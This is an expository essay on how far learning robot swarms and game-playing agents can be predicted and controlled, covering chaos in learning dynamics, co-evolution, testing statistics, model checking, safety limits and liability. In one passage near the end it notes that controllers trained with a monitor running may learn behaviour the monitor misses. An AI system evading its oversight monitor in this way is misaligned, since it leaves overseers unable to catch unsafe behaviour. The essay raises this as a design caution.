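Game theorists often study co-adaptation with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Suppose a population of red players repeatedly meets a population of blue players. Let xᵢ be the share of red players who choose move i, and yⱼ the share of blue players who choose move j. The tables A and B list the payoffs to red and blue. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, write the equations as

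dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ[(Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx].

Here (Ay)ᵢ is what move i earns on average against the blue players, and x·Ay is what the red players earn on average across all their moves. A move spreads if it earns more than the average, and it spreads faster if it is already common. The same equations describe two individual players who learn, if xᵢ and yⱼ measure how often they choose each move.

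In rock, paper, scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose 60% of both populations play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Paper beats the 60% that play rock and loses to the 20% that play scissors, so it scores 0.4 per game on average. Scissors average −0.4 and rock averages 0. Paper's share therefore grows and scissors' share shrinks, each at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per unit of time. As paper spreads, rock starts to lose and scissors start to win. The table shows both populations over one full cycle.

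| Time | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What paper earns per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |
| 12 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.4 |

A designer who studied the players at time 0 might build a machine that always plays paper. It would win at first, break even at time 4 and lose at time 8, although the rules of the game had not changed. The players' changes can still be forecast, because anyone who knows the equations and the present shares can calculate the shares at any later time. If the two populations start with different mixtures, their path is more complicated and may never repeat exactly, but it is still regular.

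### Chaos from a change in the ties

Sato and colleagues changed only the payoff for a tie. In their example, two broadcasters each choose sports, news or drama for an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama, and drama to sports. If both choose the same kind of programme, the audience may still prefer one company's version. That company gains a small amount ε and the other loses ε, so the payoffs still add up to zero.

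With ε at 0.25 or 0.5, some starting points led to chaos, in which the paths from two almost identical starting points move apart exponentially on average. A difference δ between them grows roughly as δ × exp(λt) while it is small, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Sato and colleagues give exponents for five starting points. With ordinary ties, none was chaotic. With ε at 0.25, three were, with exponents from 0.017 to 0.049. With ε at 0.5, four were, with exponents from 0.012 to 0.062. The others produced regular motion. Regular and chaotic starting points lie so close together that nobody can say in advance which kind of motion an arbitrary one will produce.

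*Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (2020) reports chaos in the ordinary game when three populations play one another, so chaos does not depend on unequal ties.

Sato and colleagues add that an opponent who notices a regular pattern in a player's learning can extrapolate it and win more often. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either in chaos or at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In this game, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

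### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose errors grow as exp(0.1t), where t counts rounds of play, and a forecaster knows how often a player chooses rock to within one in a million. The error reaches 0.1, enough to confuse 40% with 50%, when

0.000001 × exp(0.1t) = 0.1, so t = ln(100,000)/0.1 ≈ 115 rounds.

A measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 rounds. The next thousandfold improvement adds another 69. If the error instead grew by its original size each round, the first forecast would last about 100,000 rounds, and the forecast from a measurement a thousand times more precise would last about 100 million.

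With the largest exponent Sato and colleagues found, an error of one in a million would take about 187 time units to grow to 0.1. This figure is an average, since errors grow faster at some points on the path than at others.

This limit applies to people who have to measure the players. Designers can replay their own simulation even if it is chaotic, although rounding differences grow like any other error. At the rate in the example, a difference of one part in 10^16 reaches 0.1 after about 345 rounds. Nobody can measure every wheel and sensor on physical robots nearly that precisely.

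### More moves and more players

To find out whether chaos is typical or confined to a few special games, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated the payoffs of two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Each player keeps a running score Qᵢ for every move and chooses higher-scoring moves more often:

new Qᵢ = (1 − α)Qᵢ + the average payoff of move i against the opponent's current mixture

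xᵢ = exp(βQᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βQₖ).

The number α sets how quickly players forget, and β how strongly they favour the moves with the best scores. When α is 0, players remember everything and the rule corresponds to the replicator equation.

The players usually settled on fixed strategies when they forgot quickly and one player's gain was close to the other's loss. With long memories and unrelated payoffs, their strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In one chaotic game, a move that was highly likely at some times had a probability as low as 10^−72 at others. The most complicated chaos appeared when payoffs were moderately opposed, with a correlation of about −0.6, and Galla and Farmer do not know why.

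They also measured the dimension of the chaos, which is roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe the players' changing strategies. If the dimension is low, a forecaster can look for a similar moment in the past and see what followed, but similar moments hardly ever recur when it is high. If a forecaster divides each quantity into ten ranges, three quantities give 1,000 combinations and twenty give 10^20. Even games with two moves per player can be chaotic, according to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), but that chaos has a low dimension.

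Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the analysis to any number of players, p. For games with a very large number of moves and unrelated payoffs, they calculated that learning settles at a single stable point only if

α/β > √(e(p − 1)),

where e is about 2.718 and β is rescaled to allow for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty, so larger groups settle only if their members forget faster or respond less strongly to their scores. Below the threshold, the result depends on the players' interests. If their payoffs conflict, the usual result is chaos, and if their payoffs rise and fall together, there are several stable points where learning can end.

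The evidence for large groups is mainly mathematical. Ten players with ten moves each would need payoff tables with 100 billion entries, so the systematic simulations stopped at five players with four moves each. The calculated boundary matched those simulations less well than it matched the ones for two players with 50 moves. The researchers classed a run as chaotic if it had not settled or begun to repeat after 500,000 steps, although they say separate calculations of Lyapunov exponents confirmed most cases.

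The learning rules in these studies only partly resemble those used for robots. Evolution and reinforcement learning also make high-scoring behaviour more common, and Sato and Crutchfield, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2003), derive the replicator equation from reinforcement learning in the limit of very small adjustments and perfect memory. But the players in these games choose from a fixed list of moves, and in the random games they also learn what the moves they did not make would have earned. A robot learns only from its own noisy episodes, and mutation can produce new behaviour. The payoffs of a robot task are not random either, since similar movements usually earn similar scores. The share of random games that turn out chaotic therefore can't be used to estimate how often robots' learning is chaotic. It is more relevant to robotics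 that learning can be chaotic even when both the agents and the task are simple.

### Predator and prey robots

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) evolved two populations of simulated Khepera robots against each other in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree field of view. The prey had no camera but could drive at 16 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the predator. Both had infrared sensors that worked only within a few centimetres.

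Nolfi and Floreano evolved a population of 100 predator robots against a population of 100 prey robots for 100 generations, and repeated the experiment ten times from different random genomes. Each robot met the best opponents from the previous ten generations. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 50 seconds, and otherwise the prey scored 1. The 20 most successful robots in each population left five offspring each, with random mutations.

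Two types of predator and two types of prey kept returning:

- **Hiding** prey waited near a wall and fled when their sensors detected a predator. They lost to **chasing** predators, which could approach from directions their sensors did not cover.
- **Roaming** prey drove fast around the arena and outran chasing predators.
- **Ambushing** predators stayed roughly in place and struck when roaming prey came close. But they seldom caught hiding prey, because neither robot approached the other.

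Once the prey went back to hiding, chasing became effective again and the cycle could restart. In the best run, prey started roaming in generation 21, stopped 15 generations later, and started again in generations 58 and 98.

As in hide-and-seek, each robot's score depended on its opponent, so the scores could not show whether the robots were improving. Nolfi and Floreano therefore tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents from all 100 generations. If both sides had kept improving, later robots would have done better. On average over the ten runs, later robots did no better, and some lost to opponents from much earlier generations.

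Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, also ran a version of the experiment on physical robots, with 20 controllers per population and scores based on how long the prey escaped capture. The 25 generations took about 40 hours, long enough for the two sides' relative success to rise and fall once. For a few generations the predators reached the prey so quickly that they did not need to avoid walls, and they lost the ability to do so. Then the prey went back to driving fast along the walls, and predators that missed them crashed.

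Floreano and colleagues tested how a change of opponent affects which prey controllers do well. They simulated 4,194,304 controllers, one for every combination of positive and negative signs of the network's 22 parameters. Each controller faced the best predators from the first eight generations and from generation 20, nearly 40 million contests in all. The prey's average score generally fell as the early predators evolved, but the advantage of one group of controllers over another varied with the predator. When the researchers divided the controllers into 100 groups, every group contained some that achieved the maximum score. Many different controllers could therefore do well against each predator, although evolution still had to find one.

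The cycling also depended on the robots' sensors. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, both sides improved over many generations, probably because the prey could refine one strategy instead of abandoning it.

A different selection method can have a similar effect. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Simione and Nolfi (2019) trained ten robots at a time against ten opponents from a population of 80. They then ranked the newly trained robots and the original 80 by their results against all 80 opponents, and kept the best. This removed robots that had improved against their training opponents but become worse against others. Predators and prey selected this way made progress that lasted over many generations. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compares a version of this method with three alternatives,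 with ten runs of each. All four methods produced better robots in the long term, but only this one did so consistently throughout the runs. Even so, a prey could make one of its champion predators spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth.

### Chaos, several end states and chance

Similar runs can end differently even without chaos. Suppose robots meet head-on in a corridor and can pass if both keep left or both keep right. If more than half keep left, keeping left works better and spreads until every robot does it. A group that starts with 49% keeping left therefore ends differently from one that starts with 51%, but groups that start with 69% and 71% end the same way. Once a group has settled on a side, the effect of a small measurement error shrinks, whereas in chaos it keeps growing. The signalling robots' codes for food and poison seem closer to the corridor example than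 to chaos, because populations rarely changed code late in a run.

Mutation adds another kind of uncertainty. In Nolfi and Floreano's experiment, each of the 256 bits in a predator's genome had a 2% chance of changing when it was copied, which makes about five changes per offspring and 500 per generation. Nobody can tell which bits will change next, even from an exact measurement of the present population. A helpful mutation might appear in generation 20 or generation 60, even if the system is not chaotic. If it is chaotic, a single changed bit can also have much larger effects later.

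Designers can use a simulator to distinguish chance from sensitivity to the starting point. If they repeat a run from the same starting genomes with new random numbers, any difference in the result comes from chance. If they keep the random numbers and change one connection strength very slightly, any difference comes from that sensitivity. They can then check whether many such runs settle into a few outcomes, as in the corridor, or keep diverging. The predator and prey records are too short for this, since 100 generations with new mutations in each could look irregular for either reason.

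Mutation can make forecasting harder or easier. Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, added mutation to the learning equations as mistakes made at fixed rates, with no element of chance. These mistakes could lead to cycles and chaos, but they could also suppress chaos and bring the players to a Nash equilibrium.

### Averages, equilibria and the range of strategies

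Averages can be predictable even when individual rounds are not. In the table above, rock's share grows at a proportional rate equal to the share of scissors minus the share of paper. Rock's share returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so scissors and paper must have been equally common on average. The same argument applies to the other moves, so each averages one third. Sato and colleagues point out that in their game players earn the equilibrium payoff on average whether their path is chaotic or regular, although the payoff in any one round can be far from it.

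Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove a related result for very large populations whose members choose between two options that get worse as more of them use them. A warehouse with a wide and a narrow aisle can illustrate it. Suppose the delay in each aisle is proportional to the number of robots there, and the two delays are equal when 60% of the robots use the wide aisle. If all the robots learn alike, the share x in the wide aisle changes from one round to the next according to

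new x = x / (x + (1 − x) × exp(a(x − 0.6))).

The number a increases with the robots' learning rate and with the size of the population. With a = 5, a starting share of 70% becomes 59% and then 60%, where it stays. With a = 10, the robots overreact. The share goes from 70% to 46%, then 77%, then 38%, and eventually alternates between about 31% and 89%, which still average 60%.

Bielawski and colleagues prove that when the two options have different costs, fast enough learning leads to chaos, even if the agents learn at different speeds. The average share of agents using each option still converges to its equilibrium value. A manager could therefore forecast the average traffic in each aisle without being able to forecast the traffic in a particular round, or even one robot's average behaviour.

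Performance can be poor even when the average is correct. When the share of robots using the wide aisle alternates between 31% and 89%, the average delay is about 36% higher than it would be if 60% used it every time. This happens because too many robots react to the same delay at once, not because their interests conflict, since all the robots have the same goal of avoiding congestion.

Where learning settles at a single equilibrium, as it does here with a = 5, a forecaster can predict the long-run result without knowing the exact starting point. Play that doesn't settle may still stay within narrow limits. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018) shows that in ordinary rock, paper, scissors, players who start close to the equilibrium stay close to it. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) describes a model of the chaotic version,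 with ε at 0.25, that was fitted to few observations but produced an overall pattern of play almost indistinguishable from the real one.

The predator and prey robots evolved the same types of strategy in all ten runs, so the range of strategies could be forecast most reliably. The order in which they appeared was harder to forecast. In the best run, the prey gave up roaming in about generation 36, and the predators switched from ambushing to chasing two generations later, as the cycle would suggest. But the predators returned to ambushing in generation 57, one generation before the prey returned to roaming. Nolfi and Floreano explain that a population usually contains several strategies at once, that each wins only some of its contests, and that some are easier for evolution to rediscover than others.

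## How far such systems can be predicted and controlled

After ten runs of the predator and prey experiment, a forecaster could say which strategies would appear in the next run, but not when. A team deciding whether to deploy robots in a warehouse can often work with a forecast like this, because the team mainly needs to know how often something will go wrong and how much damage it could do.

### What a clean test record shows

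The simplest method is to run the robots many times and count the failures. If the chance of failure in one run is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, when no failures occur. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the limit would rise to about 0.16%.

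Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how long the robots will work. If each run represents a minute in the warehouse, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1.4 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a year, the team needs almost 1.6 million runs without a failure. Those runs would take three years on real robots, or nine days in a simulator that runs 120 times faster, like Montes-Gonzalez's.

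The limit applies only to the conditions from which the team drew its runs. Three thousand runs on a dry floor give no limit for a wet one. Replaying the same random seed 3,000 times counts as one run. If the robots keep learning after the test, their controllers change, and the limit does not cover the new ones.

The rule also counts failures but does not measure how serious they are. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, make the same point about mathematical guarantees for machine learning. Such a guarantee may show that a robot will very probably behave almost as intended, but not that the rare departures will be harmless.

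Simulated runs are cheaper than physical trials, but their results can depend on the simulator. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes tests of one swarm in two simulators of different detail and on real robots. The swarm broke some of its requirements in all three setups, and the results varied, partly because each setup handled random movement and collision avoidance differently. Averaging over many more trials might have narrowed the differences, but physical trials cost too much to repeat that often. The tests were still useful because feedback from the engineers who ran them led the designers to add an explicit "drop-off" state to the controller.

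Engineers sometimes have to choose between robot designs for a place that nobody has been able to simulate. Schiaffonati (2022), in *Explorative Experiments*, imagines a team of robots searching a building for victims after a gas leak. One version of the team has long-range communication but moves slowly, and the other moves fast but has short-range communication. Schiaffonati argues that nobody can currently tell beforehand which will do better, and that engineers should use field trials to discover how such systems behave. Comparing the two versions in a thousand simulated buildings could give the rescuers reasonable odds of choosing the better one, but the damaged building might not resemble any of those simulated.

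### Checking every case

Tests can miss a failure that occurs only in an untried situation. *Model checking* avoids this by examining every possible run of a simplified system. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the moves between them, then writes a requirement in a logic that can express "always" and "eventually". A program either confirms that every run meets the requirement or prints a run that breaks it.

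In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues applied the method to the alpha algorithm, a hand-written controller that keeps a swarm together by radio. A robot drives forward and regularly checks how many others are in range. If the number falls below a threshold, it turns round. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction to keep the swarm from bunching up.

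In the model, robots move on a square grid whose opposite edges connect. Each robot has a position, one of four headings and one of two modes, so r robots on an n × n grid have about (n × n × 4 × 2)^r states. Dixon and colleagues checked groups of two and three robots, and the last row of the table extends their formula to ten.

| Robots | States on a 5 × 5 grid | States on an 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|
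| 2 | 40,000 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 8 million | 134 million |
| 10 | about 10^23 | about 10^27 |

On the small grid, each extra robot multiplies the number of states by 200. Most checks with two robots finished within two minutes, while some with three took several hours. Simulations of the same algorithm typically use about 40 robots.

The requirement was that no robot should stay disconnected for ever. Two robots that moved at the same time always met it, but three did not. In one failing run, two robots travel north, one directly behind the other, while the third heads south. The third loses contact and turns round, but the other two never react because they still have each other as neighbours. All three move at the same speed, so the third follows the others for ever without catching up. Dixon and colleagues reproduced this failure in an ordinary simulation. It was a known flaw of the algorithm,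 which a later version addressed.

The answer also depended on how the model represented time. When robots took turns to move, the checker found failures even for two robots. The researchers concluded that taking turns was not the most realistic arrangement, although they had expected something like it to be, because real robots have no common clock. Real robots check their connections several times during each movement, so two that lose contact turn round at almost the same moment. A proof therefore applies only to the model, and someone still has to judge whether the model resembles the robots. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that a new model of the alpha algorithm gave different results from an earlier one, and leaves open whether either model is wrong.

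In that study, the number of robots also limited the checks more than the size of the grid did. One version of the model with four robots took too long to check completely, but a check restricted to some starting positions still found a failing run. Models with continuous movement are even harder to check. In one set of tests in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), the program verified every case with one or two robots almost immediately, but verified none of the nine cases with three robots within 60 seconds.

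Checking a small group can settle the question for all larger ones. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, look for a *cutoff*, a number of robots beyond which adding more cannot change the answer. For the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, their program took about nine minutes to establish a cutoff of three. Since three robots can fail, so can any larger group. They give the algorithm's threshold as two neighbours, but the failing run they describe counts a pair as connected, which fits a threshold of one. Checking larger groups directly was much harder. Five robots gave 2.76 × 10^34 states, and the check of seven ran out of time.

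This removes the limit on the number of robots for one algorithm in a simplified world without collision avoidance. Some systems have no cutoff, and the search for one may never end, because the general problem is undecidable. The result shows that large swarms have some possible run in which a robot is lost for good, but not how often they fail. Repeated simulation can estimate how common a failure is but cannot show that a failure is impossible.

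Another way to handle more robots is to track only how many are in each state, as the rate equations for stick-pulling did. If each of 40 robots can be in one of four states, there are about 10^24 combinations but only 12,341 possible sets of counts. Dixon and colleagues mention an earlier study that checked the energy use of a foraging swarm this way. Like the rate equations, this method has the weakness of leaving out the robots' positions.

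Because each method has different weaknesses, *AERoS* (2023), a procedure for building a safety case for a swarm, matches the method to the requirement. It recommends simulation or physical tests for the effect of a faulty motor, because the physics is hard to put into a formal model. It recommends a probabilistic model for questions such as how long robots stay in a given state.

Most of this work requires a controller with a short list of states, which an evolved neural network lacks. This is one reason to have the computer assemble controllers from parts people already understand.

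### Evolved networks against prepared modules

*AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method of this kind. The computer still searches for a controller that scores well in simulation, but it builds each candidate from twelve prepared modules. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach the light, avoid the light, approach other robots and move away from them. The other six are conditions for changing behaviour, such as reaching a black patch of floor or having many neighbours. The search chooses up to four behaviours, links them with conditions and tunes their settings, producing a flowchart that a person can read.

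The researchers compared the modular controllers with EvoStick, a standard evolutionary method that tunes a neural network connecting the sensors directly to the wheels. The modular controllers did better on two tasks, gathering and foraging. To check whether the search procedure explained the difference, the researchers also tuned the neural network with the procedure used for the modules. The network never did better this way than with EvoStick, so the advantage came from the modules.

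A method's inventors may choose tasks that suit it. To avoid this, *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) used five new tasks set by five researchers who did not know which modules were available. In each task, 20 e-puck robots had two minutes in an arena of about five square metres. Both methods had 200,000 simulated runs in which to design a controller, and nobody could adjust it after seeing the real robots. Each controller then ran ten times in simulation and ten times on the robots.

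| Task | Better on real robots | Loss between simulation and reality |
|---|---|---|
| Gather in a walled shelter | Modules | Severe for the network, small for the modules |
| Spread out but stay connected | Network | Larger for the modules |
| Cover the floor except black areas | About equal | A few centimetres for both |
| Cover a white square and the edge of a black circle | Modules | Severe for the network |
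| Gather on a black patch | Modules | Severe for the network, smaller for the modules |

The five researchers also designed controllers themselves, with four hours for each. They worked once with complete freedom and once with only the twelve modules, on different tasks. Their free designs also lost performance on real robots, so the reality gap is not limited to evolved controllers. Their module-based designs did better than both their free designs and those of the automatic method. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, then gave the automatic method a stronger search procedure. The new version, Chocolate, outperformed the human designers who used the same modules.

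The network in these experiments was simple, so a better evolutionary method might have closed the gap. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested nine evolutionary methods, including some of the most advanced then available, on five tasks with 20 robots. They ran each method ten times per task and compared the methods with Chocolate and a plain random walk.

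In simulation, the networks evolved by the nine methods did about as well as Chocolate, and sometimes better, and all nine methods clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, they did only marginally better than the random walk and significantly worse than Chocolate, whose performance dropped much less. The differences between the nine methods also disappeared, so choosing the best one in simulation would not have helped a designer.

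The random walk performed almost the same in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate. The evolved networks seem to have adapted to its small errors. Simulated robots slid along walls and past one another, but real ones often got stuck and clustered against the walls. The simulated robots were also identical, whereas slight differences between the real robots' sensors and motors broke up orderly circular movements. Hasselmann and colleagues had taken the usual precautions of adding noise to the simulation and varying the starting positions, but these were not enough.

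### What designers give up for predictability

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the design space, the set of all controllers that a method can produce. A larger set is more likely to contain a controller that scores well by relying on a quirk of the simulator, and a search that selects only by score will pick it. Statisticians have the same problem when they fit a very flexible curve to a few noisy points, because the curve passes through every point but predicts new ones badly.

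Restricting the set also removes good solutions. The modules did worse than the network at spreading out while staying connected, and trying more designs would not have helped if no combination of the twelve does the job well. A library without a signalling module could not have produced the misleading lights or the food signal in Floreano and colleagues' colonies.

Designers can also restrict a network without replacing it. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), a neural network sets a few quantities in a physical model of the swarm, and the model turns them into movement. These quantities control how the robots combine several prepared patterns of flow, how strongly they spread out, and how readily they switch between jobs such as searching and carrying. The network can still learn when the robots should spread out, but it cannot produce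 a way of moving that the model does not contain.

In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues say that a well-designed whole should constrain its parts without determining everything they do, much as a conductor sets the tempo but leaves the musicians some room for interpretation. Without constraints, the parts' behaviour can become chaotic, but under complete control they have no freedom to contribute anything.

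The robot experiments do not show where the best balance lies. One laboratory developed the modular method and carried out all the comparisons, mostly on short tasks of gathering or spreading out on a coloured floor. Quinn and colleagues' evolved networks kept the same strategy when moved from simulation to real robots, and so did Pasumarti and colleagues' racing drones. Restricting the design space is therefore one good way to make simulated results hold on real robots, but unrestricted networks sometimes work too.

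### What Ashby's theorems prove

People who argue that nobody can control a system too complex to understand often cite two results from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and communication. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Suppose twelve kinds of trouble can arise in a warehouse, a controller has three possible responses, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each kind of trouble.

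Each response can then turn at most one kind of trouble into a given outcome, so the three responses can turn at most three kinds into that outcome. Twelve kinds of trouble therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 different outcomes, whichever responses the controller chooses. The controller would need at least twelve responses to keep the outcome constant.

The law assumes that different troubles lead to different outcomes under the same response, so it does not imply that a controller must be as complex as the system it controls. An emergency stop breaks that assumption. If cutting the power leaves the robots standing still in all twelve cases, a single response guarantees that outcome. The law becomes an obstacle when the team wants more than stationary robots. With only an off switch, the team can prevent many kinds of harm, but it cannot keep deliveries on time through twelve kinds of trouble.

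Roger Conant and Ashby gave the second result in a 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They asked which regulators of a system make the outcome vary as little as possible, and proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. They called such a regulator a model of the system, because its responses correspond to the system's states.

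This is a much weaker sense of "model" than the title suggests. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it follows a fixed rule of this kind, without calculating tomorrow's temperature. A regulator can respond the same way to several states, or even to every state, and still count as a model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a controller must contain a simulation of the robots, or that designers who cannot predict the robots cannot control them. Success in the theorem also depends only on how little the outcome varies, so a regulator that reliably produced the same harmful outcome would count as successful.

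### Limits that hold whatever the robots do

A team can limit the effects of behaviour that it cannot predict. Suppose a robot weighs 50 kilograms and a device outside its controller caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second. Wherever the robot goes, and whether its controller is a flowchart or an evolved network, its kinetic energy is at most ½ × 50 × 1.5² ≈ 56 joules, which limits how hard it can hit something. Lowering the cap to 0.5 metres per second reduces the maximum to about 6 joules.

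Monitoring adds a limit that depends on what is happening. If sensors detect an obstacle and the brakes act after 0.2 seconds, slowing the robot by 1.5 metres per second each second, the robot travels

1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 1.5) = 1.05 metres

before it stops. A monitor that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is closer than, say, 1.2 metres will prevent a collision. On a wet floor, where the brakes might slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second each second, the stopping distance grows to 2.55 metres and the guarantee fails. So limits need a model too, but a model of brakes and floors is much easier to test than one of everything a learned controller might do.

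Limits on individual robots do not always limit what the group can do. If each of forty robots has at most 56 joules of kinetic energy, the group has at most 2,240 joules. But forty robots that all obey a speed limit can still block a fire exit. Preventing that requires a limit on the group, such as a gate that admits no more than five robots to the aisle by the exit.

A shutdown switch also requires little prediction, but somebody has to notice the problem in time, and the robots have to be safe when they stop. A warehouse robot can usually stand still, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, so it needs a safe way to land.

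A monitor can miss effects that travel through what Kopetz and colleagues call *hidden channels*, flows of information that the sender does not know about and the designers have left out of their model. For example, one robot might leave water on the floor that slows the next, which then holds up a third. These channels can create unexpected loops of cause and effect. If the designers train the controllers with the monitor running, the search may also find behaviour that the monitor misses, just as it finds loopholes in simulators.

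### Agents that pass their tests alone

Companies usually test a robot or a program before selling it, and a warehouse may then combine products from several suppliers. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) study what can go wrong when such products interact. A global specification describes what the designer wants from the whole system, but in practice the designer has to replace it with a local specification for each agent, such as a reward for reaching a target quickly. Altmann and colleagues call behaviour emergent when it satisfies all the local specifications but violates the global one.

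Their two examples take place on small grids. Each agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a target. Some agents plan a route, and others learn one by reinforcement learning. The researchers prepared each agent without the other present.

In the first example, two agents have to collect all the coins on a grid in as few steps as possible. One agent starts equally far from two coins. If it chooses the coin closer to its partner, the partner gets there first. The same thing happens at every later coin, so the agent follows its partner around and collects nothing. In 15 of 20 random arrangements of coins, both the planning and the learning agents showed unwanted behaviour of this kind.

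The second example has two rooms joined by a door. Each agent's target is in the other room, and both start at the same distance from the door. Either agent would walk through if it were alone, but the two arrive at the same moment and block each other until the program stops them after 30 steps.

The researchers prevented both problems by changing the local specifications. In the coin task, the learning agents considered whether another agent stood on the way to a coin, and the planning agents' penalty for each step varied slightly across the grid. These changes saved at least four steps on average. At the door, the learning agents finished in 13 steps when one of them first took a short detour. The planning agents needed 16.8 steps on average after the researchers changed the penalty for moving through part of the room. But the researchers designed these remedies after seeing what had gone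 wrong, and for maps they knew completely. They acknowledge that their environments are simple and that, in practice, nobody may have an accurate global specification.

Counting the squares between each agent and the door is enough to predict the deadlock, although Altmann and colleagues place their examples in a class of emergence that they describe as not predictable. The example does show that two agents that always succeed separately can always fail together, so an agent's success rate when it acts alone puts no limit on its failure rate with others.

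Testing robots in pairs can also miss failures that appear in larger groups. The alpha algorithm, for example, worked for two synchronous robots but failed for three. Products from ten suppliers can be combined into 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more. The team would know how large a group it has to check if the system had a proven cutoff, but few systems do.

In a more recent study, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language-model agents play a game in which pairs tried to choose the same name for something. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. Some groups strongly favoured particular names even though the agents showed no such preference when tested individually, so a test for bias in single agents would have missed the bias of the group.

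Measurements on single agents can still help predict a group's behavior if the model also includes how the agents meet. Lerman and colleagues calculated how often robots would find sticks from the speed and detection range of one robot, and their equations gave useful forecasts for the team. In the doorway example, the missing information was equally simple: when each agent arrives, and what it does if the way is blocked. A supplier could report how its robot behaves when another robot is in front of it, which would be more useful to a warehouse than many more tests in an empty room.

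### Who is responsible for what nobody predicted

If a group of learning robots causes damage that nobody foresaw, it may seem unfair to blame anyone. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such cases create a "responsibility gap". Marino and Tamburrini set out the argument in steps:

1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal use, and so cannot choose their own actions accordingly.
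2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building and using the robot to the damage.
3. A person can be responsible only for something over which they have control.
4. So none of them is responsible, and since nobody else is either, the damage has no responsible party.

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step as a general rule. It may hold for moral blame, but the law also assigns *liability*, the duty to pay for damage, to people who did not control what happened. Parents can be liable for what their children do, owners for their pets, and factory owners for damage their workers cause. Manufacturers can be liable for accidents with their products without proof that they could have predicted them, on the principle that whoever takes the profit should also bear the costs. In such cases, society decides which risks to accept and how to compensate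 the people they harm.

This answers the claim that the victims of unpredictable robots would have nobody to turn to, though Marino and Tamburrini accept that there can be cases where nobody deserves moral blame. They also warn that adapting the existing rules to learning robots will be difficult. Groups of robots complicate liability further because the damage may come from a combination of products that each worked as its maker promised. In Altmann and colleagues' doorway example, neither supplier's agent broke its own specification. A rule could make the operator who combined the two agents liable, since the operator profits from the combination and is best placed to test it.

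Matthias's argument also assumes too close a link between prediction and control. A team that cannot predict its robots can still cap their speed, limit how many enter an aisle and install a switch that stops them. If it does none of these things and someone is hurt, the team can be morally blamed for running the robots without limits, because it controlled that decision even if nobody could have foreseen the particular accident. The argument is stronger when the team took every reasonable precaution and the damage happened in a way that no one had reason to suspect. Liability without blame is most useful in those cases.
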